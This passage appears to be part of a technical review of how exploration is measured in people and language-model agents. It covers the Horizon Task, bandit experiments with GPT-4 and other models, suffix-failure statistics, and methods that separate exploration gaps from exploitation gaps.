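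The remaining 86% is an upper limit on true randomness, because it includes the effects of earlier games, where people were looking and anything else that differed between the two occasions. In simulations, the method also underestimated the consistent part by about a third.

The information bonus and the noise grew by a similar factor when the horizon was longer. Wang and Wilson suggest that people may give less weight to the payouts they have seen. A choice in the model depends only on which machine has the higher total, so halving the weight on payouts has the same effect as doubling everything else, including the information bonus and the noise. A higher noise estimate therefore doesn't show that a person has added randomness, and an agent that only paid less attention to rewards could appear to value information more.

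Luo and colleagues combined data from 1,392 people and 1,270,695 trials and trained seven kinds of neural network to predict the first free choice. If the extra variability at the long horizon contained hidden patterns, flexible networks should learn them and predict long-horizon choices almost as well as short-horizon ones.

The networks did fit better overall. Given each participant's identity, they reached a pseudo-R² of 0.312 to 0.385, compared with 0.217 for the standard model. In more concrete terms, the best network gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 0.65, and the standard model gave them 0.58. But the difference between the horizons remained:

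| Information available to the networks | Accuracy, horizon 1 | Accuracy, horizon 6 | Gap in points | Gap for the standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current game | 81.1% | 73.1% | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Current game and participant's identity | 81.9% | 75.9% | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Current game, first games only | 82.8% | 75.3% | 7.5 | 11.3 |
| Current and earlier games | 78.4% | 73.0% | 5.4 | 6.1 |

When given the participant's identity, the networks predicted choices about two points better than the standard model at both horizons, so the gap between horizons stayed at six points. For first games, they predicted choices worse than the standard model at both horizons, probably because 1,392 games are few for training a neural network. The gap narrowed most for these games, but given the worse predictions, this isn't evidence that the networks found hidden patterns there.

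In the longer games, people's choices became more predictable as fewer choices remained. We would expect this if people varied their choices to explore. But they also knew more about the machines by then, so their choices might have become more predictable anyway.

These results are evidence that random exploration is partly random, but they don't prove it. A network can find patterns only in the data it receives, and Luo and colleagues had no record of gaze, movement, attention or boredom. Without the relevant data, even predictable choices can look random. For example, an epsilon-greedy program usually takes its random picks from a pseudo-random number generator, which computes each number from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the seed and the code could predict every pick, but a network given only the program's choices and rewards could not. Despite their paper's title, Luo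 and colleagues say that the remaining gap does not by itself establish irreducible randomness.

### Language models on the same tasks

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, gave language models two bandit tasks for which human data already existed. The first, which 45 people had played, lasted ten rounds and had two machines with fixed average payouts. The second, which 31 people had played, lasted 300 rounds and had four machines whose average payouts drifted. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and the reasoning models o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Several newer generations have since overtaken all of them.

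The share of exploiting choices did little to distinguish information seeking from random choice. With two machines, people picked the one with the higher average so far 89% of the time. Thompson sampling did so 88% of the time, and the language models ranged from 84% to 96%. UCB and epsilon-greedy both had a rate of 91%, although only UCB seeks information.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a choice model with parameters for randomness, a bonus for uncertainty, and a tendency to repeat the last choice. An agent usually knows more about the machine it has just played than about the others, so without the third parameter, a habit of repeating choices could look like avoidance of uncertainty.

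With two machines, the models that answered directly chose more randomly than people and showed less directed exploration. Asking them to think out loud first made their choices less random and raised their uncertainty bonus, in DeepSeek-V3's case above the human level. More reasoning had a similar effect on o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. At its high reasoning setting, o3-mini was less random than people and had a larger uncertainty bonus.

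Another analysis in the same paper, however, suggested that o3-mini explored too little and settled on machines that did well early. It assumed that an agent adds random noise to each machine's average, and it measured how fast that noise shrinks as the agent plays the machine. The two results may be compatible, since the second analysis doesn't model an uncertainty bonus and could underestimate how much an agent explores if its choices contain little noise.

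The four-machine task was harder because the payouts drift, so a player has to return to machines that paid poorly earlier. The uncertainty bonus stayed negative for Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 even when they wrote out their reasoning, and the reasoning models showed almost no directed exploration. People had the lowest regret. Reasoning still reduced the models' regret considerably, in some cases to near the human level, so the models earned more without seeking information effectively.

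A low uncertainty bonus can also come from a mistaken belief about the task. In the fitted model, an agent becomes less sure about a machine it has not played for a while. An agent that thinks the payouts are fixed does not, so it lacks that reason to return to the machine. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the language models committed too strongly to certain machines early on, as if the payouts were fixed. UCB showed a similar pattern, even though it is designed to seek uncertainty.

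More recently, Akke and colleagues applied a similar analysis to the five language models that chose laboratory experiments. They used one statistical model to estimate the value and uncertainty of every candidate experiment, then fitted how strongly each of the two influenced each agent's choices. The method correctly separated UCB from greedy choice. The language models picked experiments with low uncertainty more often than any of the six statistical strategies did, whether or not the models used reasoning. Giving them a tool that reported uncertainty helped only partly. So the benefit of reasoning that Zhang and colleagues saw with two machines does not extend to every larger search.

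A model can also predict human exploration without itself exploring. Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on human choices from 160 psychology experiments, including the Horizon Task. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) reports that Centaur predicted people's choices in the Horizon Task about as well as a specialised cognitive model. But when Centaur played the games itself, it showed no horizon effect, and its choices did not improve over a game as people's did.

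Namazova and colleagues illustrate the difference between predicting choices and making them with a program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice. Suppose a person plays machine A until it stops paying and then switches to B. The program is wrong only at the switch, because it is given the person's actual choices up to that point. If it has to play by itself, it may never switch. To test whether an agent explores, an evaluator therefore has to let the agent make its own choices and give it the results.

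### Replaying the same choice in software

Wang and Wilson could show each game to a person only twice, and they had to hide the repetition. With a program, an evaluator can restore exactly the same state and repeat the same choice thousands of times. For a language model, the forced choices are lines in the prompt, and a fresh prompt removes any memory of earlier games. If the model answers directly, the evaluator may be able to read off its probability of choosing each machine. If it reasons first, the evaluator has to estimate that probability from many runs, because the reasoning can differ each time.

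An evaluator can run each prompt repeatedly to measure how much of the variability comes from sampling. Suppose a model picks the lower-paying machine 30% of the time over a large set of prompts. If all the variability came from sampling, two runs of the same prompt would disagree 42% of the time, by the same formula as for people. If they disagree only 21% of the time, half of the variance comes from sampling and half from differences between the prompts. The evaluator can then swap the machines' names or their order to see whether these irrelevant details account for some of the second half.

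A language model assigns a score to every possible next token, and much of the sampling noise comes from how the program then picks one. The *temperature* setting determines how strongly the program favours tokens with high scores. If the token for machine A scores 1 higher than the token for machine B, the program picks A over B with probability 0.73 at a temperature of 1 and 0.88 at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, it always picks A. The same prompt should then always produce the same answer, although small numerical differences between runs can prevent this on some systems.

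Zhang and colleagues ran the models without built-in reasoning at low, default and high temperatures and found no systematic change in the fitted parameters. The "random exploration" in those fits was therefore probably not mainly sampling noise. Some of it may have been a consistent response to prompt features that the choice model left out.

Directed exploration needs no randomness, so an agent can still do it at temperature 0. But changing the temperature changes the agent, and results at 0 may not describe a model that people use at 1. An evaluator can keep the temperature at its normal setting and vary only the number of choices left. If the model's probabilities for two equally well-known machines become more even when more choices remain, its choices become more variable with a longer horizon, as people's do. The temperature setting cannot be the cause, because it stayed the same.

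## Detecting failure to explore in language models

An agent's choice on a fixed history shows what it prefers at one moment. A persistent failure to explore, in which an agent drops a good option and never returns to it, shows only over a whole run. The lost reward may take many hundreds of rounds to become clear, and a language model needs a new prompt for every round. Researchers therefore look for signs of the failure in the agent's choices, where they appear much sooner than in its reward.

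### A hundred rounds with five buttons

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit with five buttons. The best button pays 1 with probability 0.6, and each of the others pays 1 with probability 0.4. A run lasts 100 rounds. In every round, the prompt describes the task, states the number of rounds and gives the history so far. The researchers limited each set-up to 10 or 20 runs because the GPT-4 experiments alone took about 50,000 queries.

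Regret theory is of little use for runs this short. For win rates of 0.4 and 0.6, the Lai-Robbins formula gives about 57 presses of each inferior button in 100 rounds, or almost 230 for all four, which is more than twice the length of the run. A run has to be about 280 rounds long to fit the presses the formula requires.

Total reward is also too noisy for reliably detecting a failure to explore. Over 100 rounds, an agent that always presses the best button earns 60 points on average, and one that never presses it earns 40. An agent that always presses it in half of its runs and never presses it in the other half averages 50, about as much as Thompson sampling. With ten runs, the standard error of that agent's average is about 3.5 points, which is larger than the 1.4-point difference between the median scores of Thompson sampling and the greedy agent.

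### Suffix failures, minimum fraction and greedy fraction

Krishnamurthy and colleagues used three statistics that depend on the choices more than on the total reward:

- A run has a *suffix failure* at round t if the agent never chooses the best option from round t to the end. The *suffix failure frequency* is the share of runs in which this happens, usually with t at the halfway point.
- The *minimum fraction* is the share of rounds that went to the least-chosen option. Multiplying it by the number of options gives a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the agent chose all options equally often.
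- The *greedy fraction* is the share of rounds in which the agent chose an option with the highest average reward so far.

The following invented record shows how they work. Two agents play ten rounds with three buttons, of which A is the best. Each cell gives the button pressed and the reward.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committing agent | A 0 | B 1 | C 0 | B 1 | B 0 | B 1 | B 0 | C 0 | B 1 | B 1 |
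| Rotating agent | A 0 | B 1 | C 0 | A 1 | B 0 | C 0 | A 1 | B 1 | C 0 | A 1 |

The committing agent never pressed A from round 5 on, so its run has a suffix failure. It pressed A once in ten rounds, so its scaled minimum fraction is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. From round 4 on, when every button has an average, it made the greedy choice in six of seven rounds, so its greedy fraction is 0.86. The rotating agent has no suffix failure. Its scaled minimum fraction is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and its greedy fraction is 3/7, or 0.43, counting ties as greedy.

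The two agents fail in opposite ways. One stopped collecting the evidence that could have corrected its low estimate of A, so a longer run would help only if something other than the observed averages led it to try A again. The other keeps collecting evidence but never acts on it, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a *uniform-like failure*. In this failure, the minimum fraction stays high as the run continues.

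### What GPT-4 did

The prompts varied in five ways. Each prompt described either buttons or advertisements, either listed every past round or summarised the history as counts and averages, and asked for either a single choice or probabilities. Some prompts also hinted at the need to explore, and some allowed step-by-step reasoning. The basic set-up used buttons, a list of every past round and a single choice, with no hint or reasoning, at temperature 0. The table compares some of the GPT-4 results, from ten runs per set-up, with 1,000 runs of each classical agent.

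| Agent | Median points | Suffix failures, second half | Scaled minimum fraction | Greedy fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 49.4 | 1% | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| UCB | 51.0 | 2% | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Greedy | 48.0 | 48% | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4, basic | 52.6 | 50% | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4, basic, temperature 1 | 54.0 | 40% | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4, basic, giving probabilities | 46.6 | 0% | 0.41 | 0.45 |
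| GPT-4, successful prompt | 49.4 | 0% | 0.33 | 0.69 |

The basic set-up had a higher median reward than Thompson sampling, but in half of its runs it never pressed the best button in the second half of the rounds. This warning sign, called a suffix failure, was supported by a longer test of 20 runs of 500 rounds each. Over 60% of those runs had suffix failures, and the reward was now far below that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

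The greedy fraction alone would not have revealed the failure to explore. The basic set-up made the greedy choice in only 52% of rounds, less often than Thompson sampling. It tended to stay with one button for many rounds, whether or not that button had the best average.

When GPT-4 gave probabilities and a program drew the button from them, the suffix failures disappeared, but the model no longer narrowed its choices. A scaled minimum fraction of 0.41 is higher than it may look, because chance makes the counts uneven and even an agent that picks uniformly at random would average only about 0.75 over 100 rounds. In runs of 200 rounds, the fraction did not fall as it did for the classical agents, and reward was low.

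One prompt avoided both failures. It included a hint to explore, a summary of the history, and a request for step-by-step reasoning with a reminder at the end. In 40 further runs of 200 rounds each, 3% had suffix failures. Replacing the summary with the raw history raised this to 12%. GPT-4 could therefore explore in this task when it didn't have to do the counting itself, but a suitable summary is harder to provide in tasks with more options or changing circumstances.

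Krishnamurthy and colleagues also asked whether single decisions would reveal the cause of the failures. They generated histories of 30 rounds with random play, UCB and Thompson sampling, and gave GPT-3.5 and the classical agents 50 histories from each source. They recorded how often each agent chose the button that looked best so far or the one tried least. The results depended heavily on the source. UCB chose the least-tried button in 46% of the random histories but in only 9% of its own. Two GPT-3.5 set-ups that failed in complete runs had rates the researchers considered within the reasonable range of the classical agents. The researchers could not tell from these decisions whether the models were too greedy or too uniform.

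Fifty decisions may be too few to distinguish an agent that rarely returns to the best button from one that does so more often. An agent that returns with probability 5% per round misses the best button for the whole second half of a 100-round run about 7% of the time, compared with 60% for an agent that returns with probability 1%. In 50 separate decisions, we would expect 2.5 returns from the first agent and 0.5 from the second, a difference that chance could easily hide. The histories also mixed differences in average reward with differences in how often each button had been tried, which the forced choices in the Horizon Task keep separate.

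### What a low failure rate can hide

Adding noise to a model's choices is enough to remove suffix failures. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B in 20 runs of 500 rounds. At temperature 0, 90% of the runs had suffix failures and the model chose the best option in 10% of rounds, as it would if it stuck with one option throughout each run. At temperature 1.5, no runs had suffix failures and the model chose the best option in 68% of rounds. Regret fell from 90 to 35, compared with 18 for UCB. But a lack of suffix failures doesn't show that a model seeks information, because an agent that picks among five buttons at random has a suffix failure only about once in 90,000 runs.

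Average reward can also improve while suffix failures become more common. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bandits with five options, then tested it in 64 runs of 300 rounds. The untrained model earned 0.79 per round and had no suffix failures at the halfway point. The best trained version, rewarded for matching UCB's choices, earned 1.05 but had suffix failures in 9.4% of its runs. UCB earned 1.04 and had them in 4.7%, and the greedy agent had them in 25%. The trained model and UCB differ by only three runs (six against three), so that difference could be chance.

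However, the model's written reasoning suggests a mechanism. In 98% of its explanations, the trained model used a version of the UCB bonus that omitted the total number of rounds and depended only on how many times it had played the option. Unlike the real bonus, this version doesn't grow while the agent plays other options, so the agent has no growing incentive to return to an option it has dropped. The model did not follow its formula exactly, but this version matched its choices better than the real UCB formula did.

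A suffix failure may also be an acceptable risk if the run really ends soon. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, study agents that always play the option with the highest score

score = (wins + α) / (plays + β)

With α = β = 0, the agent is an ordinary greedy agent. With α = β = 2, one loss on the first play lowers an option's score to 2/3 instead of 0, so the agent needs more evidence before it gives up on the option. Larger values make the agent less likely to settle on the wrong option, but it loses more reward testing weak ones. In simulations with fixed horizons, agents with well-chosen values matched or beat Thompson sampling, even though they can still settle on the wrong option permanently.

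In the five-button task, an agent that never presses the best button in the last 50 rounds loses about 10 points. If this happens in 5% of runs, the average loss is half a point per run, the same as from two or three presses of an inferior button. An agent that knows the horizon could reasonably accept that risk to avoid more testing. At a rate of 50%, the average loss is 5 points per run, the same as from 25 such presses, so this trade-off doesn't justify the behavior of the basic GPT-4 set-up.

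The names of the options can also change the result. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave three options either random strings as names or names that suggested high and low rewards. It scaled regret so that 1 means always choosing the worst option. In a clothing-recommendation task, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15 with random strings, the same as UCB, and 0.56 when the names drew on everyday knowledge and pointed to the wrong option. A failure under one set of names could therefore come from a mistaken expectation about the rewards. The match with UCB is limited evidence of good exploration, because each option always gave the same reward in these runs, so a single try was enough to learn its value. Models also explored much more when all rewards were negative than when all were positive.

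### Searches with traps

Later studies replaced the bandit with tasks in which an agent can find good solutions only by looking beyond an early success. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, built three such tasks and scored each run by the best solution the agent had observed, so trying a bad one cost nothing except a query:

- In the peak task, the agent asks for the height of a hidden curve at points between 0 and 10. The curve has seven low hills and one high, narrow peak.
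- In the tree task, some branches start with high rewards and soon stop improving, while others start low and end much higher.
- In the clause task, the agent sets 15 variables to true or false and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of one condition on four variables.

In the clause task, the agent gets no partial credit for the repeated condition, so changing one variable at a time gives no hint until all four of its variables are right. Without that condition, the score cannot exceed a third of the maximum. A random setting meets it with probability 1/16, so 24 random tries find it 79% of the time. The comparison script for this task uses half of its queries to try random settings, then makes small changes to the best one. The other two scripts are similarly simple. The table shows average scores with 48 queries, as a share of the maximum, from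 at least 40 runs each.

| Agent | Peak | Tree | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple script | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5, queries split over four separate runs | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

JafariRaviz and colleagues designed both the traps and the scripts, which gave the scripts an advantage on these tasks. Splitting the queries across separate runs tests the agent without relying on the scripts. Four separate runs with 12 queries each cannot beat the best possible single run with 48, because a single run could ask the same 48 questions. If splitting helps, the agent must be using its single run badly. For example, if an agent succeeds with probability 0.30 given all the queries and 0.20 given half of them, two half-length runs succeed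 at least once with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which is higher than 0.30.

For GPT-5, splitting the queries four ways made a large difference only in the tree task, where each new run was another chance to enter a good branch. Extra queries did not improve GPT-5's search in the peak task, where its score fell from 0.85 with 36 queries to 0.72 with 48, while the script's score rose from 0.94 to 0.97.

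Periodic summaries raised the peak score of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.33 to as much as 0.62. They replaced the transcript with a sorted list of the points already tried. They also identified the unexplored gaps, so the program that wrote them helped decide where to look.

### Choosing between two peers

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses a two-option bandit. A language model passes arithmetic questions to one of two peers, A and B, which answer correctly with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. Before each of 50 rounds, the model sees how often it has asked each peer and how often that peer was right. The prompt warns that a peer with few attempts may be underexplored. The researchers ran the task 30 times with each of three models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

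UCB usually chose A more often than B but kept trying both. The language models tended to give nearly all questions to one peer, and in many runs that peer was B. This pattern doesn't by itself prove poor judgement, because 50 rounds provide little evidence about a gap of 0.1 in success rate. Even if an agent asks each peer 25 questions, B gives more correct answers about one time in five. The models also favoured one peer heavily when both had a success rate of 0.5, where the choice of peer doesn't affect the expected number of correct answers.

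Wider gaps between the peers' success rates are more informative. When A's success rate was 0.1 and B's was 0.5, Qwen2.5-7B still frequently gave nearly every question to A, even though asking B a few questions would usually have shown that B was better. GPT-5 varied its choices somewhat more than the other two models but still often settled on one peer.

A further experiment gave the Qwen model two peers with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and measured the share of runs in which it chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds. With the ordinary prompt, the share was 50%, the same as if the model had picked a peer at random and never switched. It was 23% when the prompt included the UCB formula and 0% when a calculator supplied the UCB scores. The model could act on a score that included the value of trying a neglected peer, but the calculator had worked out when to explore.

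### Testing too little or too often

An agent may repeat a choice to learn more about it, so repetition isn't always a failure to explore. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) introduces Wellocate, a simulated laboratory where an agent searches 160,000 candidates, each a string of four letters. The agent has 15 rounds of four tests each, then nominates one candidate and is scored only on that candidate's true value. Each reading has random error with a standard deviation of 7.3% of the true value, so a high reading may be luck, and repeating the test helps the agent check it. Most candidates do not work, and the laboratory rejects orders for them.

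The *re-testing share* is the share of tests that went to candidates the agent had already ordered. Karim and Keon compared the models with scripts given the same budget. The "guessing rule" tries one-letter changes to its best candidate and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times per round. The "model-guided rule" estimates how much each letter adds and tests the candidates it predicts will be best. The table shows results for an artificial landscape and for GB1, a real protein dataset with scrambled letters. The best candidate in each has a value of 8.76.

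| Agent | Artificial: re-testing share | Artificial: final pick | GB1: re-testing share | GB1: final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.9% | 7.62 | 63.3% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 7.70 | 91.9% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.0% | 7.76 | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.1% | 7.67 | 19.4% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 7.69 | 11.1% | 4.90 |
| Guessing rule | 23.8% | 7.87 | 0.9% | 6.09 |
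| Model-guided rule | 37.6% | 7.93 | 22.6% | 5.61 |

On the artificial landscape, the models' final picks differ little in quality, although the share of tests they spent on re-testing ranges from 14% to 94%. Three models re-tested far more than the scripts did and never tested some better candidates. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched about as widely as the guessing rule but often nominated a candidate after a single lucky reading. If it had spent its last round on re-tests, it would have recovered only about a quarter of what it lost by nominating the wrong candidate.

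The right share of re-tests depends on the landscape. The best GB1 candidates differ by much more than the measurement error, so one reading usually ranks them correctly and re-testing is mostly a waste. On the artificial landscape, the ten best candidates are within a third of the error's standard deviation of one another, so one reading can't reliably rank them. Karim and Keon chose the guessing rule's number of re-tests for each landscape after seeing which number worked best, an advantage the models did not have.

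The models that re-tested too much seem to have done so mainly because they lacked ideas for new candidates. On GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates in 60 tests. On the artificial landscape, neither a summary of past readings nor a description of how the landscape worked changed the re-testing share by more than five percentage points. A list of ten untried candidates cut re-testing sharply in all three models. On GB1, it raised the final picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three points. An evaluator who saw only the repeated tests might have mistaken this lack of ideas for unwillingness to explore.

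### Newer models without noise

Newer models can learn a lot from experiments they choose themselves, at least when every result is exact. *ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten systems a small programming language with 31 hidden rules and a manual that was partly wrong. For example, the command to print 100 prints 127. Each system could run up to 48 experiments in four rounds, then had to solve 70 new problems without running any code. Each system did the whole task three times, starting over each time.

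Claude Opus 5 scored 3.8% before exploring and 89.0% in its best run, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 11.0% to 88.1%. No system scored above 11.0% when it had the same number of turns but received no results from the language, so thinking longer could not replace the experiments. Experiments drawn at random from templates were also nearly useless, with a median score of 5.7%.

Success was not reliable, however. Kimi K3 scored 79.0% in one run and 5.7% in another, although every run of every system used at least 45 of its 48 experiments. The number of experiments is therefore a poor measure of how well a system explored. Repeating the final problems without new experiments changed a run's score by only a few points, so the spread did not come from those problems.

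*ExplorationBench* also compares each system's own exploration with a replay, in which the system is given the experiments from its best run instead of choosing them. The median score is 67.4% for the best of three exploration runs and 41.2% for a single replay. Much of this gap may come from picking the luckiest run, since the median of the systems' three-run averages is only 43.0%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that choosing experiments helps a system learn from them.

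## Separating what an agent found from how it used it

An agent that fails on a search task may never have found what it needed, or it may have found it and then chosen badly. If the task has one right answer, an evaluator can distinguish these failures by checking whether that answer appeared in the agent's results. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) does this for agents that search for the item a conversation refers to. In 70–92% of the stronger models' failures, the right item never appeared. When it did appear, the models chose it 87–91% of the time. Search was therefore their main weakness, although the items they found may also have been easier to recognise.

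This check isn't enough for a maze with many prizes, where an agent may have found some good ones but not others. The evaluator then has to work out how much the agent could have earned using what it had found.

### The exploration gap and the exploitation gap

Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, divide an agent's regret into two parts. After each episode, they give the agent's whole history to a perfect planner, a program that finds the most rewarding route using only what the agent has seen. They then compare three returns, where a return is the total reward of an episode:

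exploration gap = R* − R(planner)

exploitation gap = R(planner) − R(agent)

regret = exploration gap + exploitation gap

R* is the highest return possible with full knowledge of the map. The planner makes no mistakes, so if it earns less than R*, the history must lack some information. The rest of the regret is the return the agent failed to earn with the information it had.

In the paper's example, the highest possible return is 15. The agent first earns 9, the most anyone could earn with its knowledge, so its regret of 6 consists entirely of the exploration gap. In the next episode it tries an unfamiliar route and earns only 3, which raises its regret to 12. But the planner can now use the new route to earn 12, so the exploration gap has fallen to 15 − 12 = 3, and the exploitation gap is 12 − 3 = 9. An evaluator who looked only at regret would think the agent was getting worse, even though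 its exploration gap had halved.

An exploitation gap is not necessarily a fault. The agent in the example already knew how to earn 9, so it gave up 6 points to try the new route. It learned how to earn the other 3 points only during the episode. An agent that was trying to earn as much as possible but planned badly could have the same gap, and the formula doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### A random walk and GPT-4o

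Grams and colleagues tested language models on grids of rooms containing balls worth 1 to 10 points each. In each episode, an agent had a limited number of moves and could pick up at most three balls. The map stayed the same between episodes, and the prompt included an instruction to explore and collect information that might help the agent earn more. The table shows results from the last episode, averaged over grids of 4 × 4, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 rooms. The gaps are given as shares of the highest possible return.

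| Agent | Coverage | Agent's return | Planner's return | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 69% | 3.1 | 14.2 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 11.4 | 14.2 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58% | 13.1 | 15.0 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67% | 9.9 | 16.1 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Mistral Large | 79% | 13.9 | 19.2 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| o1-mini | 88% | 11.8 | 19.4 | 0.06 | 0.38 |

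GPT-4o earned more than three times as much as the random walk, but the planner could earn the same amount with either agent's history. GPT-4o had therefore found no more useful information by the last episode than the random walk had. The random walk had covered more states, but the extra ones apparently contained little that the planner could use within its limits of three balls and a fixed number of moves.

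The random walk took longer to get there. Its exploration gap averaged 0.49 over all episodes, compared with 0.35 for GPT-4o. In the last episode, the random walk had the smaller gap on the smallest grid (0.28 against 0.37), but GPT-4o had the smaller gap on the largest grid (0.26 against 0.34). Some of these differences could be due to chance, since GPT-4o was run only five times per map.

An agent's own return is a poor measure of exploration. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than o1-mini in the last episode, but a planner given o1-mini's history could have earned much more than one given Claude's. Claude mostly collected rewards it already knew about, although it was instructed to explore.

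The exploration gap also depends on how a model interprets its instructions. When Grams and colleagues told Gemma 2 9B to ignore the task and just visit new states, its exploration gap in the last episode was 0.26, compared with an average of 0.60 under the ordinary prompt. Mistral 7B's gap was still 0.57 under the stricter prompt. Gemma could explore better than its first result suggested, while Mistral's problem was probably not just a misunderstanding of the prompt. All the models tested are from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

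### When there is no perfect planner

The method works on these grids because they are small and nothing in them is random, so a program can try every route between the known balls. Grams and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best route is infeasible in many environments. They tried a language model, Llama 3.3, as the planner, but its returns did not reliably distinguish good exploration from bad. If a planner overlooks a prize in the history, the evaluator will wrongly conclude that the agent never found it.

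Noisy rewards cause a different problem. In the earlier task with two peers, the weaker peer can have the higher observed success rate by luck, even after the agent has asked each peer 25 questions. A planner given only that history would pick the weaker peer. The agent would then have an exploration gap of 0.1 per question, the difference between the peers' true success rates, despite dividing its questions equally. An agent can also earn more than the planner's expected reward by luck, which would make its exploitation gap negative.

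*Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) avoids this dependence on luck by scoring the decision instead of its result. Its agents can read records before they travel, and in some of its worlds reading a record can lock a change that the agent needs, so gathering information may be a mistake. A solver goes through every possible sequence of actions and outcomes to compute two values. V*(o) is the chance of success if the agent acts perfectly from now on, given the records o it has read, and Q(o, a) is the chance if it first takes action a and then acts perfectly. The agent's loss at each step is V*(o) − Q(o, a).

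In the earlier two-pull task, starting with machine B was worth 1.108 and starting with machine A was worth 1.10. By the same formula, an agent that started with A would lose 0.008 whatever the machine paid. This approach gives an agent credit for a sensible experiment even if it reveals nothing useful. But it requires a world small enough for the solver to enumerate and an evaluator who knows how likely each outcome is.

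Both methods compare the agent with a planner that makes perfect use of the history. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) instead compares the agent's action with the best one under the agent's own estimated beliefs. Suppose an agent has seen a prize in the kitchen, misremembers it as being in the bedroom, and goes to the bedroom. Grams and colleagues' planner would go to the kitchen, so the agent would have an exploitation gap, but its belief-action gap would be zero because the bedroom is the best choice given its beliefs. An evaluator with both measures could tell a memory error from a bad decision if the estimate of the agent's beliefs is accurate.

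An alternative that takes less work is to divide exploration into effective and wasted parts according to the final reward. In *Clearing the Fog*, Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026) measure the information E that an agent gathers beyond what the task requires, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the final reward is R, they count R · E as effective and (1 − R) · E as wasted. The difference, which they call exploration efficiency, simplifies to (2R − 1) · E. All exploration in a perfect run therefore counts as effective, and more exploration lowers the score of any run with a reward below 0.5. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the measure counts exploration in successful runs as effective whether or not it contributed to the success.

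Their own results also show the opposite problem, in which the measure gives a lower score to an agent that explored more and earned more. On the hardest shopping tasks, an agent trained with their method earned 0.45 on average, compared with 0.23 for a baseline that hardly explored. Yet the agent's efficiency was −0.12, while the baseline's was 0.00.

### Finding errors in the agent's moves

In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) look for moves that no reasonable strategy would make. Their method needs only the map and a record of the agent's moves, not knowledge of the best strategy.

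The agent moves through a grid in which some squares contain tasks. It learns what a square contains only by stepping on it. Some tasks depend on others, and the agent has to complete one particular task, the goal. When it finds a task, it learns which tasks must come before and after it, but not where they are. If it finds a task before completing the ones it depends on, it has to complete those first and then come back.

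A task is *pending* if the agent knows where it is and has met its requirements but has not yet completed it. At every step, the situation determines which destinations are useful:

| Situation | Useful destinations | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| No task is pending | Unvisited squares next to visited ones | Explore |
| The goal is pending | The goal's square | Exploit |
| Other tasks are pending and no unvisited squares remain | The squares of those tasks | Exploit |
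| Other tasks are pending and unvisited squares remain | Both kinds of square | Either |

Park and colleagues allow either choice in the last situation because the agent cannot know which is better. A longer route through unvisited squares may be better if one of them contains a task the agent needs.

Entering an unvisited square or completing a pending task counts as progress and is never an error. Any other move is an error if it doesn't bring the agent closer to any useful destination. This rule misses some errors when there are several destinations, because an agent could walk back and forth between two of them forever and always be approaching one.

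To catch this, Park and colleagues compute a *stale score* for the moves since the agent last made progress. It increases by one for each of the following:

- The agent closes a new loop.
- It crosses between the same two squares for a third or later time.
- It visits the same square for a third or later time.

When there are several useful destinations, a move that raises the stale score is an error. The rule permits two crossings of the same connection because an efficient explorer may have to go down a dead end and come back, but it never needs to cross a third time.

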